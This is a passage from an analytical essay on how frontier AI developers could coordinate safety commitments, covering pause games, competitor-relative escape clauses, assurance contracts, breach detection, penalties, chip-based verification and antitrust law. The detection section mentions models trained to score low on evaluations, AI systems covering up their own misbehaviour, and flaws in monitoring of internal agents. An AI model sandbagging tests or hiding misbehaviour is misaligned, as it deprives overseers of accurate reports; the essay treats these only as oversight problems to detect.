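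In a prisoner's dilemma, it makes a large difference whether such a promise is binding. If developer A is bound to do whatever B does, then with the payoffs of the first example, B gets 4 by being careful and 2 by being careless. B is therefore careful and A follows, so one binding promise is enough to make both careful. If A only expects to follow, B has to consider that A could get 5 instead of 4 by being careless when B is careful, and B is likely to be careless as well.

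Developers that each promise to pause if others do can all be sincere and still end up waiting, as in a stag hunt, because nobody breaks such a promise if nobody goes first. Anthropic declines to go first because a pause by one lab would change who leads but accomplish much less than a joint pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recalls the 2023 open letter that asked all labs to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, in his view because none could be confident that the others would follow.

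The condition also has to mean the same thing at every company. In November, Pachocki proposed common limits that would be based partly on perplexity, and Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that Altman backed them. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token.

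Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 900 on the logarithmic scale Pachocki uses, but one splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500. The first model's error is 0.72 per token and the second's is 0.60. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, so only the second model would seem to have passed that range. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but it would not help outsiders check the values OpenAI has published, which come from the company's internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

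### Permission to loosen if others do not

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues studied the safety frameworks of thirteen organisations. At least six, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, compared their own risk with that of competitors' models in a way that could justify weaker safeguards.

OpenAI's clause, headed "Marginal risk", is in the April 2025 framework, which OpenAI still applied to Astra in September 2026. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for using the clause. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other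 developer's.

Google DeepMind's text is looser. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It cut that line in September but still says that some measures protect society only if "all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". It may also lower the security around a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

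Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In 2023 it allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 the company could do so if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

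Version 3.0, from February 2026, changed the condition. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic can now cite even a careful rival as a reason not to pause if that rival is close behind, which the older wording did not allow.

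Such a rival will usually exist. In November, Amodei said that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rule allows Anthropic to continue but doesn't require it to, and the company still delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks.

Other companies build the comparison with other models into the definition of the tier. In Meta's 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical tier only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would be critical on a literal reading, because an attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test.

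### Do the reasons for loosening hold up?

The developers mainly argue that safeguards achieve little once a similar model is available without them. Anthropic, in its 2025 policy, called the extra risk from lowering its own safeguards in that case "small". OpenAI says in its policy that a rival's release would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce risk.

Cost is the other reason. None of the frameworks mentioned it when Williams and colleagues read them, but OpenAI has since been more open about it. InfoCom reports that the company paused training of its most capable models at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power.

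For deliberate misuse, the main argument holds only if attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from combining it with another model. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold.

The argument is weaker for accidents, because each careless developer adds a separate risk. If one model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second model that does the same exposes more people to it. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

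A company that loosens its safeguards may also increase its legal liability. The earlier safeguards would be evidence that it had foreseen the danger, and courts in some jurisdictions can hold several contributors to a harm liable even if none of them could have prevented it alone.

### How several clauses lower everyone's standard

Suppose three signatories have safeguards at level 8 on the scale from 0 to 10, and an outsider releases a similar model at level 4. The agreement lets each signatory loosen its safeguards as long as they stay half a level above those of the weakest comparable developer, so all three can drop to 4.5 without breaking it. If the outsider's next release is at level 2, they can drop to 2.5. The least careful developer then sets the standard, which Williams and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

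Signatories can cause the same effect by misjudging each other, even without an outsider. Developers do not publish all their safeguards, so a rival may underestimate them. Suppose two signatories start at level 8, and each underestimates the other's safeguards by one level and moves to half a level above its estimate. The first estimates the second at 7 and drops to 7.5. The second then estimates the first at 6.5 and drops to 7. After five moves each, they are at 3.5 and 3. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the other developer stops this decline only if the margin is at least as large as the error.

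Williams and colleagues also describe a slower process, in which each reduction looks harmless. If six developers each raise total risk by 5 percent, it ends up 34 percent higher. If all six do this with four successive models, it more than triples. An agreement could prevent this by measuring every change against the risk on the day of signing, instead of the risk just before the latest reduction.

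Removing the escape clauses altogether would weaken the agreement, because the threat of retaliation helps deter cheating when signatories deal with each other repeatedly. But retaliation should hurt the party that cheated. A developer that weakens its protection against biological misuse may save some money and time, while the public bears most of the added danger. It would be better for an agreement to let signatories respond to a breach by speeding up releases below the threshold or by excluding the offender from shared research.

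### Contracts that start once enough developers have signed

An assurance contract removes the problem of who goes first, because each party signs a promise that takes effect only when a stated number of parties have signed.

Suppose each of six developers gives up 3 units by adopting the common floor. Each adoption reduces the danger to all six, including the adopter, by an amount worth 1 unit to each.

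| Number that adopt | Payoff to each adopter | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | 0 |
| **1** | −2 | 1 |
| **3** | 0 | 3 |
| **4** | 1 | 4 |
| **5** | 2 | 5 |
| **6** | 3 | – |

No developer would adopt the floor alone, and under a contract that takes effect only if all six sign, none can end up doing so. A developer gets 3 by signing and 0 by refusing if the other five have signed, and it loses nothing by signing if they have not. But a developer that expects the contract to fail has no reason to sign, so the contract will fail if all six expect it to.

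The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a remedy in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). If too few developers sign the contract, a guarantor pays those who did. Suppose the payment is 0.5 units. A developer that signs then gets 0.5 instead of 0 if others refuse, and 3 instead of 0 if they all sign. Signing is now a dominant strategy, so all six sign and the guarantor pays nothing.

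This works only if every developer values the agreement. If one thinks the danger is negligible, it would refuse to sign, the contract would fail, and the guarantor would have to pay. If each of six developers independently has a 90 percent chance of signing, a contract that needs all six has a 53 percent chance of succeeding, compared with 98 percent for one that needs only four.

But a lower threshold makes it tempting to stay out. A developer that expects four others to sign gets a payoff of 4 without joining and only 2 by joining. Tabarrok's payment does not change this, because signatories receive it only if the contract fails.

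Counting signatures may also be the wrong test, since four companies far from the frontier could satisfy it while the leaders kept racing. A contract for AI developers would probably have to name the companies that must sign, which would give each of them a veto. It would also need penalties, as the promises in Han and colleagues' simulated race did, because the payoffs above depend on every signatory complying.

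### A conditional pledge by researchers

A proposal from May 2026 applies the same idea to individual researchers. Each would pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months once enough colleagues across the frontier developers had made the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or keep coming to work but do only safety research. They would first answer a survey about what conditions they might accept. The proposal lists seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, and draws on a moratorium in which biologists agreed to stop work towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

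Researchers would risk angering their employers. Those on H-1B work visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and participants in China might face government scrutiny. The organisers would have to confirm, without exposing anyone, that each person worked at a frontier developer, and the proposal offers no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Its author was also unable to run it.

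Secrecy would protect signatories but make the pledge harder to trust. A public website would show how many people had signed at each company without naming the companies. A researcher deciding whether to stop work could not tell whether the signatories held important jobs or had actually stopped when the time came. A walkout would also slow development less as AI takes over more of the research, so the pledge may become less effective before enough people sign it.

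AI workers only had to sign the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, so its success does not show how many of them would give up months of work.

### When a coalition holds together

Members can leave an agreement after joining, and outsiders may benefit without ever joining. Economists who study environmental treaties call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Scott Barrett applied this test in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

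In the example with six developers, suppose there is no fixed entry threshold, and members keep to the floor as long as they gain from it. A coalition of four is then stable. If one member left, the remaining three would only break even and would give up the floor, so the leaver would get 0 instead of 1. An outsider has no incentive to join, because it gets 4 outside and would get 2 as a member. A coalition of six is not stable, because a member that left would get 5 instead of 3 while the other five kept to the floor.

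Greater danger does not necessarily lead more developers to join. If each adoption were worth 2 units to every developer instead of 1, two members would be enough to make the floor worthwhile. The stable coalition would then shrink from four to two, because the others could rely on those two to continue without them. This resembles Barrett's finding that a treaty without outside enforcement can attract many members mainly when full cooperation would add little to what countries achieve alone.

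Rivalry changes the numbers because an unsafe outsider takes members' customers as well as benefiting from their care. If each member loses 0.6 units of business to every outsider, members of a coalition of four end up 0.2 units worse off and the coalition breaks up, so the floor is worthwhile only with at least five members. The agreement would be harder to start, and one developer would still do better outside.

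Signatories can close the gap with benefits that only members receive. At any size from four upwards, an outsider in the original example gives up 2 units by joining, so a member benefit worth more than 2 would bring in everyone. For AI developers, the benefit might be access to shared safety tools, test results or computing power.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team has designed incentives of this kind for a treaty between states that would halt work on superintelligence. Members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for beneficial purposes. Non-members would lose access to advanced chips and might face import bans on their AI services. Developers could copy the rewards more easily than the penalties, which mostly require government powers.

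### Late entrants and open-weight developers

A company whose models are far below the first threshold gives up almost nothing by signing, and it may gain access to members' safety research. It has more reason to leave when its model is about to reach a tier, because the safeguards then begin to cost it money. Signatories should therefore try to recruit newcomers early and make withdrawal a slow process.

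The MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposed treaty would give a withdrawing state 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and the state would still face sanctions or sabotage if it then raced for superintelligence. An agreement among companies could keep its minimum standards binding on a departing developer for a notice period. If that period were longer than the lead the developer hoped to gain, it would gain little by leaving.

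A floor that bars open release above a threshold stops developers that publish their weights from distributing their best models in their usual way, so they lose much more than companies that sell access through an API. They also do more damage by staying out of an agreement, because anyone can run a published model, and signatories whose clauses let them loosen their commitments can cite it as a reason to do so. Microsoft's framework compares its models with the open-weight models already available. OpenAI wants discussions of international standards to cover both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

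An agreement can still give defenders time if open-weight developers refuse to join. Suppose an outsider publishes an equally capable model eight months after the signatories restrict theirs. Defenders can spend those eight months using the restricted model to find vulnerabilities and fixing them. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic says cyber defence was already limited by how fast flaws could be fixed rather than found. The value of the delay therefore depends on how fast companies can make repairs.

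### Chinese developers and the American lead

Chinese developers are the most disputed outsiders. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the American lead in raw capabilities at 4 to 8 months. In November Amodei said that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Both figures are judgments, and the size of a lead depends on which capabilities one compares.

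Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between 12 and 23 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months if Chinese developers kept their pace. The AI Futures Project argues that they would slow down, because much of their progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States. Its members estimate that if the United States stopped completely, China would need about a year to catch up.

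A simple calculation shows what this estimate implies. Let L be the lead in months of normal frontier progress, g the leaders' new speed as a share of their old one, and v the followers' speed once the leaders slow down. If v is greater than g, the followers catch up after

L/(v − g) months.

If a developer with a six-month lead stops completely (g = 0) and a rival takes a year to catch up, v is one half. If copying did not matter, v would be 1. The table shows how much difference this makes.

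| Leaders' speed | Catch-up time if v = 0.5 | Catch-up time if v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete stop** | 12 months | 6 months |
| **A quarter of the old pace** | 24 months | 8 months |
| **Half the old pace** | Never | 12 months |

The calculation helps to explain how Amodei can reject a pause and still want a slower pace. He opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. If v is about one half, leaders can slow to half speed and keep their lead, but they would lose it within a year if they stopped. If Chinese developers need American models much less than the AI Futures Project thinks, leaders would lose their lead even at half speed.

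Nobody has published a reliable value for v, and it would probably change during a slowdown. Chinese companies could spend more on their own research once there was less to copy, and American researchers could move abroad. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks a halt by the leading country alone would most likely fail, because the country in second place would catch up and carry on. It wants China and the countries that control the supply of advanced chips in the coalition from early on.

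Security is another reason to slow down. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state, so a faster race might only give China more capable models to steal. The AI Futures Project suggests that holding back capabilities while quickly improving security could give the United States a larger lead later. This depends on companies using the time to improve security, which an agreement would have to require.

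A limit on release would give Chinese developers less to copy and would not slow American research, although thieves could still steal the weights. American developers may therefore accept a common rule on release more easily than one on training.

The AI Futures Project proposes American rules that tighten if China regulates and loosen if it accelerates. A company agreement could include a similar clause, but signatories would have to notice a shrinking lead in time. Suppose they stop development with a lead of six months and plan to resume when it falls to two. If they lose half a month of lead for each month they wait, they can wait eight months. If they actually lose a full month, they can wait only four, and with reviews every six months, the lead would be gone by the first review.

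## Detecting and penalising a breach

Reviews protect signatories only if reviewers can find out what a developer has done. Four breaches matter most in an agreement on tiers, and each leaves different evidence.

| Breach | What could reveal it | How a developer could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| **An unreported internal model** | Evaluators inside the company, records of large training runs, staff | Keep it on systems that evaluators cannot see |
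| **A weakened evaluation** | An outside audit that repeats the test | Train the model to score low |
| **A release above the agreed condition** | Customers, public testing, incident reports | Supply a few large customers privately |
| **Computing power used for another purpose** | Records of computing jobs, checked against customers' bills | Have a customer do the work and send back the results |

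Evaluators with enough access can identify a developer's unreleased models. In November 2026, METR identified three recent ones at Anthropic that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But Anthropic supplied the codenames, so this is weak evidence that evaluators would find a model a developer wanted to hide.

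Large training runs are harder to conceal because they need many chips. If a company owns 100,000 chips and its records account for 88,000, an auditor can ask about the other 12,000, then check a random sample of the recorded jobs. *Part III* of a report on security hardware for AI chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) calculates the odds of detection for a similar inspection at a chip factory. The chance of finding at least one violation follows the same formula as the unilateralist's curse, with p as the share of items the inspector examines and N as the number that break the rules.

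Suppose a developer splits a forbidden training run into 500 jobs and labels them as customer work. An auditor who checks 1 percent of all jobs has a 99 percent chance of opening at least one of them, but must also recognise it as forbidden. If the whole run is a single job, the chance of opening it is only 1 percent, so the auditor should check every large job and sample the small ones.

Repeating a test does not help if the model has learned to fail it. The AI Futures Project suggests training the model further on the same kind of task to bring out hidden ability, and having AI auditors search the company's research records for signs that someone taught the model to underperform. Both require much more access than an ordinary customer has.

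The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company uses its computing power, if the government protects the whistleblowers and harshly penalises violations. Hiding a large breach usually requires several people to keep quiet. If ten employees know about it and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent.

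Incident reports can reveal problems that others missed, but often only after something has gone wrong. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. The records behind such reports may be incomplete. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour. Its three-week stress tests at Anthropic and OpenAI found new vulnerabilities in both companies' systems for monitoring internal AI agents.

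Investigators may also have more records than they can read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside team that studied the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site at OpenAI and delegated much of its analysis to AI agents, though it considered them much less reliable than human researchers.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

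Earlier in 2026, a developer could control what its evaluators published. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the summary before publication. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provided some precedent for a shared auditor, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they used internally.

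Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

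OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* outlines the assessors' tasks, and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms in more detail.

| Developer | Evaluator | Work under way or agreed |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | METR | Risk assessments with employee-like access |
| **Anthropic** | SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological part of the August risk report; needs approval to publish |
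| **Anthropic** | Accenture | Model evaluations and simulated attacks; still at an early stage |
| **OpenAI** | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers |
| **OpenAI** | METR | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run |
| **OpenAI** | Transluce | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
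| **OpenAI** | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. A safety researcher told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem able to interview staff. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, which removes much of the protection a whistleblower would need. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

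Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms. According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Even if justified, the dismissals could discourage others from talking to evaluators.

Companies have some reason to be cautious about giving outsiders access, since each one is another route for a leak. In August, METR reported two security incidents of its own, although it believed the attackers had obtained no sensitive information.

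A more basic problem for an agreement is that evaluators may not be checking for compliance. As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could spend months studying a model's behaviour without learning that another team had started a forbidden training run.

Holland & Knight notes that Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, while a developer chooses its evaluators and can end a voluntary arrangement. Some evaluators also have other business with the developer. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued against such commercial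 ties in an open letter.

### Findings that rivals cannot check

Secrecy is a particular problem when the people who need a finding are competitors. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drove the speedup could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that METR's assessment began before the embedded evaluators' work and was separate from it.

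If an auditor tells signatories only whether a developer has complied, they have to trust the auditor's judgment on close cases. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes one such case. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

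A plausible breach is enough to justify another review, but probably not a fine. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. That finding did not establish that the company had passed a threshold. An agreement therefore needs separate rules for a proven breach, a suspected breach and a safety case that the developer has failed to support.

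### How large a penalty has to be

Let G be what a developer gains from a breach, q the probability of detection, and F the penalty. A developer that cares only about money will comply when

qF > G.

If a breach would gain a developer $2 billion and has a 40 percent chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed $5 billion to make the breach unprofitable on average. Signatories can reach that total by taking back the $2 billion and adding a fine of just over $3 billion. If they only take back the gain, a breach is still profitable on average, because the developer has a 60 percent chance of keeping the money.

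Using several ways to detect a breach reduces the penalty needed to deter it. If auditors, whistleblowers and computing records have independent chances of 40, 25 and 20 percent of revealing a breach, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 36 percent. The chance of detection then rises to 64 percent, and the penalty has to exceed only about $3.1 billion. The benefit is smaller if the same false record would deceive both the auditor and the staff.

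Delay raises the penalty needed to deter a breach. If the penalty comes three years after the breach and the developer discounts future losses by 10 percent a year, a $5 billion penalty has to rise to about $6.7 billion to have the same deterrent effect. The detection lag in the repeated game has a similar effect, but there the punishment is the loss of future cooperation.

Nobody knows the value of q, the probability that evaluators detect a breach. Signatories could estimate it by planting mock breaches and counting how many the evaluators find. If they found 8 out of 20, the estimate would be 40 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 19 to 64 percent. Over that interval, the penalty needed to deter a breach would range from $10.5 billion down to $3.1 billion. The mock breaches would also have to be as well hidden as real ones for the estimate to be accurate.

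### What false alarms cost honest signatories

Evaluators can also accuse a developer that has complied. If a is the probability of a false alarm, an honest developer expects to pay aF and a cheat expects to pay qF. Honesty therefore pays when

(q − a)F > G.

The table keeps the gain at $2 billion and the chance of detection at 40 percent.

| Chance of a false alarm | Penalty needed | Expected cost to an honest signatory |
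|---|---|---|
| **0%** | $5.0 billion | Nothing |
| **1%** | $5.1 billion | $51 million |
| **5%** | $5.7 billion | $286 million |
| **10%** | $6.7 billion | $667 million |

A developer that values the agreement at less than the figure in the last column would refuse to sign, even if it intended to comply. Automatic penalties are also likely to hit many innocent companies when breaches are rare. If one signatory in ten cheats, and alarms are raised for 40 percent of cheats and 5 percent of compliant signatories, 53 percent of all alarms are false.

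A second stage greatly reduces the risk of punishing honest developers. Suppose an alarm only starts an investigation, which confirms 90 percent of real breaches and clears 90 percent of innocent developers. The chance of punishing a cheat falls from 40 to 36 percent, while the chance of punishing an honest signatory falls from 5 to 0.5 percent. The penalty needed is still about $5.6 billion, but the expected cost to an honest signatory drops from $286 million to $28 million.

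### Temporary punishment when nobody can be sure

Cartels face the same uncertainty. Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that agree to limit output but can see only the market price, not what the others produce. A low price may mean that someone has cheated or that demand has fallen.

In the model, the firms choose a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreed output. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so every price war results from bad luck. The firms still have to carry out the price wars, because cheating would become worthwhile if they ignored low prices.

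An AI agreement could use an auditor's alarm as the trigger. Take the values from the detection-lag example again: R = 3 if everyone complies, T = 5 for defecting alone, P = 1 if everyone defects, and δ = 0.9. After an alarm, all signatories race for L periods and then return to the agreement. If K = δ(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ), complying is worthwhile when

(q − a)K(R − P)/(1 + aK) ≥ T − R.

The term 1 + aK appears because false alarms make the agreement itself less valuable, so a developer has less to lose by cheating.

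| Detection | False alarms | Shortest punishment that works | Average payoff with that punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 5% | 5 periods | 2.69 |
| **40%** | 10% | 8 periods | 2.32 |
| **40%** | 15% | None | – |
| **16%** | 0.25% | 12 periods | 2.97 |

In the top row, the signatories spend a fifth of their time racing even though nobody has cheated. Permanent punishment would also deter cheating, but it would lower the average payoff to 2.38, which is a good reason to make the punishment temporary.

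In the bottom row, two independent auditors, each as accurate as the one in the top row, must both raise an alarm. They detect far fewer breaches, so the punishment has to last longer, but the signatories almost never use it. Their average payoff is therefore close to the 3 they would get without false alarms. Requiring stronger evidence can be worthwhile even when it means more breaches go unpunished.

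In Green and Porter's model, firms punish everyone because they cannot tell who cheated. An evaluator inside an AI company can usually tell whether that company has broken the agreement, so signatories could punish it alone, for a fixed time, without going back to racing.

### Who can impose a penalty

In Han and colleagues' simulated race, an outside institution could slow down a developer that had broken its promise. Developers that sign a real agreement have to find someone with the power to do this.

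| Penalty | Who imposes it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Publicity** | Evaluators, staff, journalists | In use |
| **Forfeited deposit** | A third party holding the money | Only an idea for AI developers |
| **Contract damages** | A court or arbitrator | The law exists, but no known agreement among developers sets damages |
| **Loss of computing power or shared research** | Suppliers, governments or other signatories | Proposed |
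| **Action over broken public promises** | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The power exists |
| **Fines under a statute** | Regulators and courts | Exist in California and the European Union |

Publicity is an easy penalty to impose, but it can do the most harm to the companies that are most open. METR's finding about the speed of Anthropic's progress made headlines because Amodei was calling for a slowdown. A developer that gives evaluators no access avoids such reports. Signatories could correct this by treating refusal of access as a breach in itself.

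A deposit solves the problem of a developer that cannot pay a penalty. Each signatory would leave, say, $5 billion with a third party and lose it after a proven breach. If the deposit earned 4 percent and the company could have earned 10 percent elsewhere, it would cost the company $300 million a year. That is a lot for a small developer, but signatories could scale each deposit to what the developer would gain by cheating.

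Contract damages have limits as a penalty. Courts normally base them on the injured party's loss, which rivals would struggle to prove, and don't increase them to account for breaches that go undetected. A contract can fix the sum in advance, but American courts may refuse to enforce a sum far above a reasonable estimate of the loss. A clause that set damages at $5 billion because only 40 percent of breaches are detected could be challenged on that ground, and a deposit might be too.

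Losing computing power would stop a developer more directly than a fine. But a company that owns its chips can keep running them, and signatories cannot order suppliers to cut a developer off. Signatories can withdraw access to their shared research, but this only matters if they have built up enough of it. A leader that contributes more than it receives might lose little.

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, which may include breaking a public safety promise. It would be much harder for the agency to act over a secret promise to a competitor. For a first deception of this kind, the agency usually obtains an order governing the company's future conduct, and large fines follow only if the company breaks that order. The FTC has obtained the amount in the example before, when Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking a 2012 privacy order. The agency had opened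 an inquiry into AI developers by October 2026, according to Tom's Guide, but an inquiry is an early step and may not lead to a penalty.

California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. If signatories wrote the common tier into their frameworks, breaking the agreement could also break state law. However, the maximum fine for one violation is a 5,000th of the $5 billion in the example. California has also sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports.

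The European Union's AI Act sets a higher limit on fines for providers of general-purpose models, at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion, which would not deter a breach worth $2 billion even if detection were certain. The fine also applies only to breaches of the Act. No existing penalty reliably reaches the level in the example, though several together might, especially if the developer also lost customers and staff.

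### Checking compliance or building rules into chips

A different approach is to make cheating technically difficult. Aarne and Petrie study a proposal to support agreements between states by giving each AI chip an extra processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. In one design, the processor proves what the chip has been used for, so others can check compliance. In a stricter design, it blocks work that breaks an agreed set of rules.

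Their model has two states and treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, with a value of 0. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 and winning the race is worth W. If d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and w is the first defector's chance of winning if it does not, neither state gains by defecting when

W(1 − d)w < 1.

With W = 1.5 and d = 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as w is below 74 percent. If W is 2, the limit falls to 56 percent. Aarne and Petrie chose these values as reasonable assumptions, and their conclusions are sensitive to W.

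They expect the first defector to gain a smaller advantage under checking alone than under rules built into the chips. With checking alone, the other state learns of the breach quickly and can immediately use its own chips without restriction, so w stays fairly close to 50 percent. With built-in rules, a state that finds a way around them can race while its rival's chips are still restricted. With the same W and d, the agreement would be stable at a w of 55 percent, but defection would be worthwhile at 85 percent.

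Built-in rules still have an important advantage, because a state has to find a flaw before it can cheat. Physical tampering would probably be slow and limited to a few chips at a time. Aarne and Petrie worry more about a software flaw that unlocks many chips at once. Under an agreement that relies on checking, both sides keep unrestricted chips, so a breakdown could very quickly lead to a reckless race. Fear of such a race might also deter the first breach.

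The process for updating the rules could increase a defector's lead. In one version, each set of rules expires, and chips lock unless the main states approve a new set. A state that had freed its own chips could then refuse its approval and disable everyone else's. Letting a single state extend the old rules would prevent this, but a state could secretly use the same power to avoid stricter rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring several approvals, or designing the signing system so that nobody can approve two conflicting versions.

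Inspecting chips is more likely to catch large violations than small ones. If a factory tests one chip in a thousand, it has a 63 percent chance of catching a batch with 1,000 compromised chips. Stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised chip, which the factory would have a 0.1 percent chance of catching.

The model fits companies less well, because a developer that loses a race can still have a profitable business. If losing is worth 0.6 instead of 0, with W = 1.5 and d = 10 percent, the limit on w falls from 74 to 57 percent. An agreement among companies would then have to detect a breach before the defector gained much of a lead. Developers could start without special chips by giving a common auditor access to their data-centre records, but relying on those records would require more trust than relying on a tamper-resistant processor.

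## What competition law allows

Signatories that arrange audits and penalties also need to consider whether their agreement is legal. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rival companies may promise one another. An agreement to hold back AI models resembles one of the kinds of agreement that US courts treat most severely.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies between companies that restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints, and they use two main standards to identify them.

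Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which means they look at what an agreement does to competition and weigh its benefits against its harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons for making them. These include agreements between competitors to set prices, divide up customers or territories, or restrict output.

In a typical output restriction, competitors agree to produce less so that prices rise. Developers that agree to delay their models are also competitors promising to withhold products that customers would buy, even if they don't want higher prices. Holland & Knight expects a court to view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

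Courts sometimes make an exception for an industry that cannot work without cooperation. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a college sports association because teams cannot play each other without common rules, but the association still lost. AI developers would have difficulty making the same argument, since they already sell models without agreeing on release thresholds or safety tiers.

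The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their loss. Suppose a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 a month less to each of 30 million customers for a year. Their loss would be $360 million, and the companies could owe $1.08 billion.

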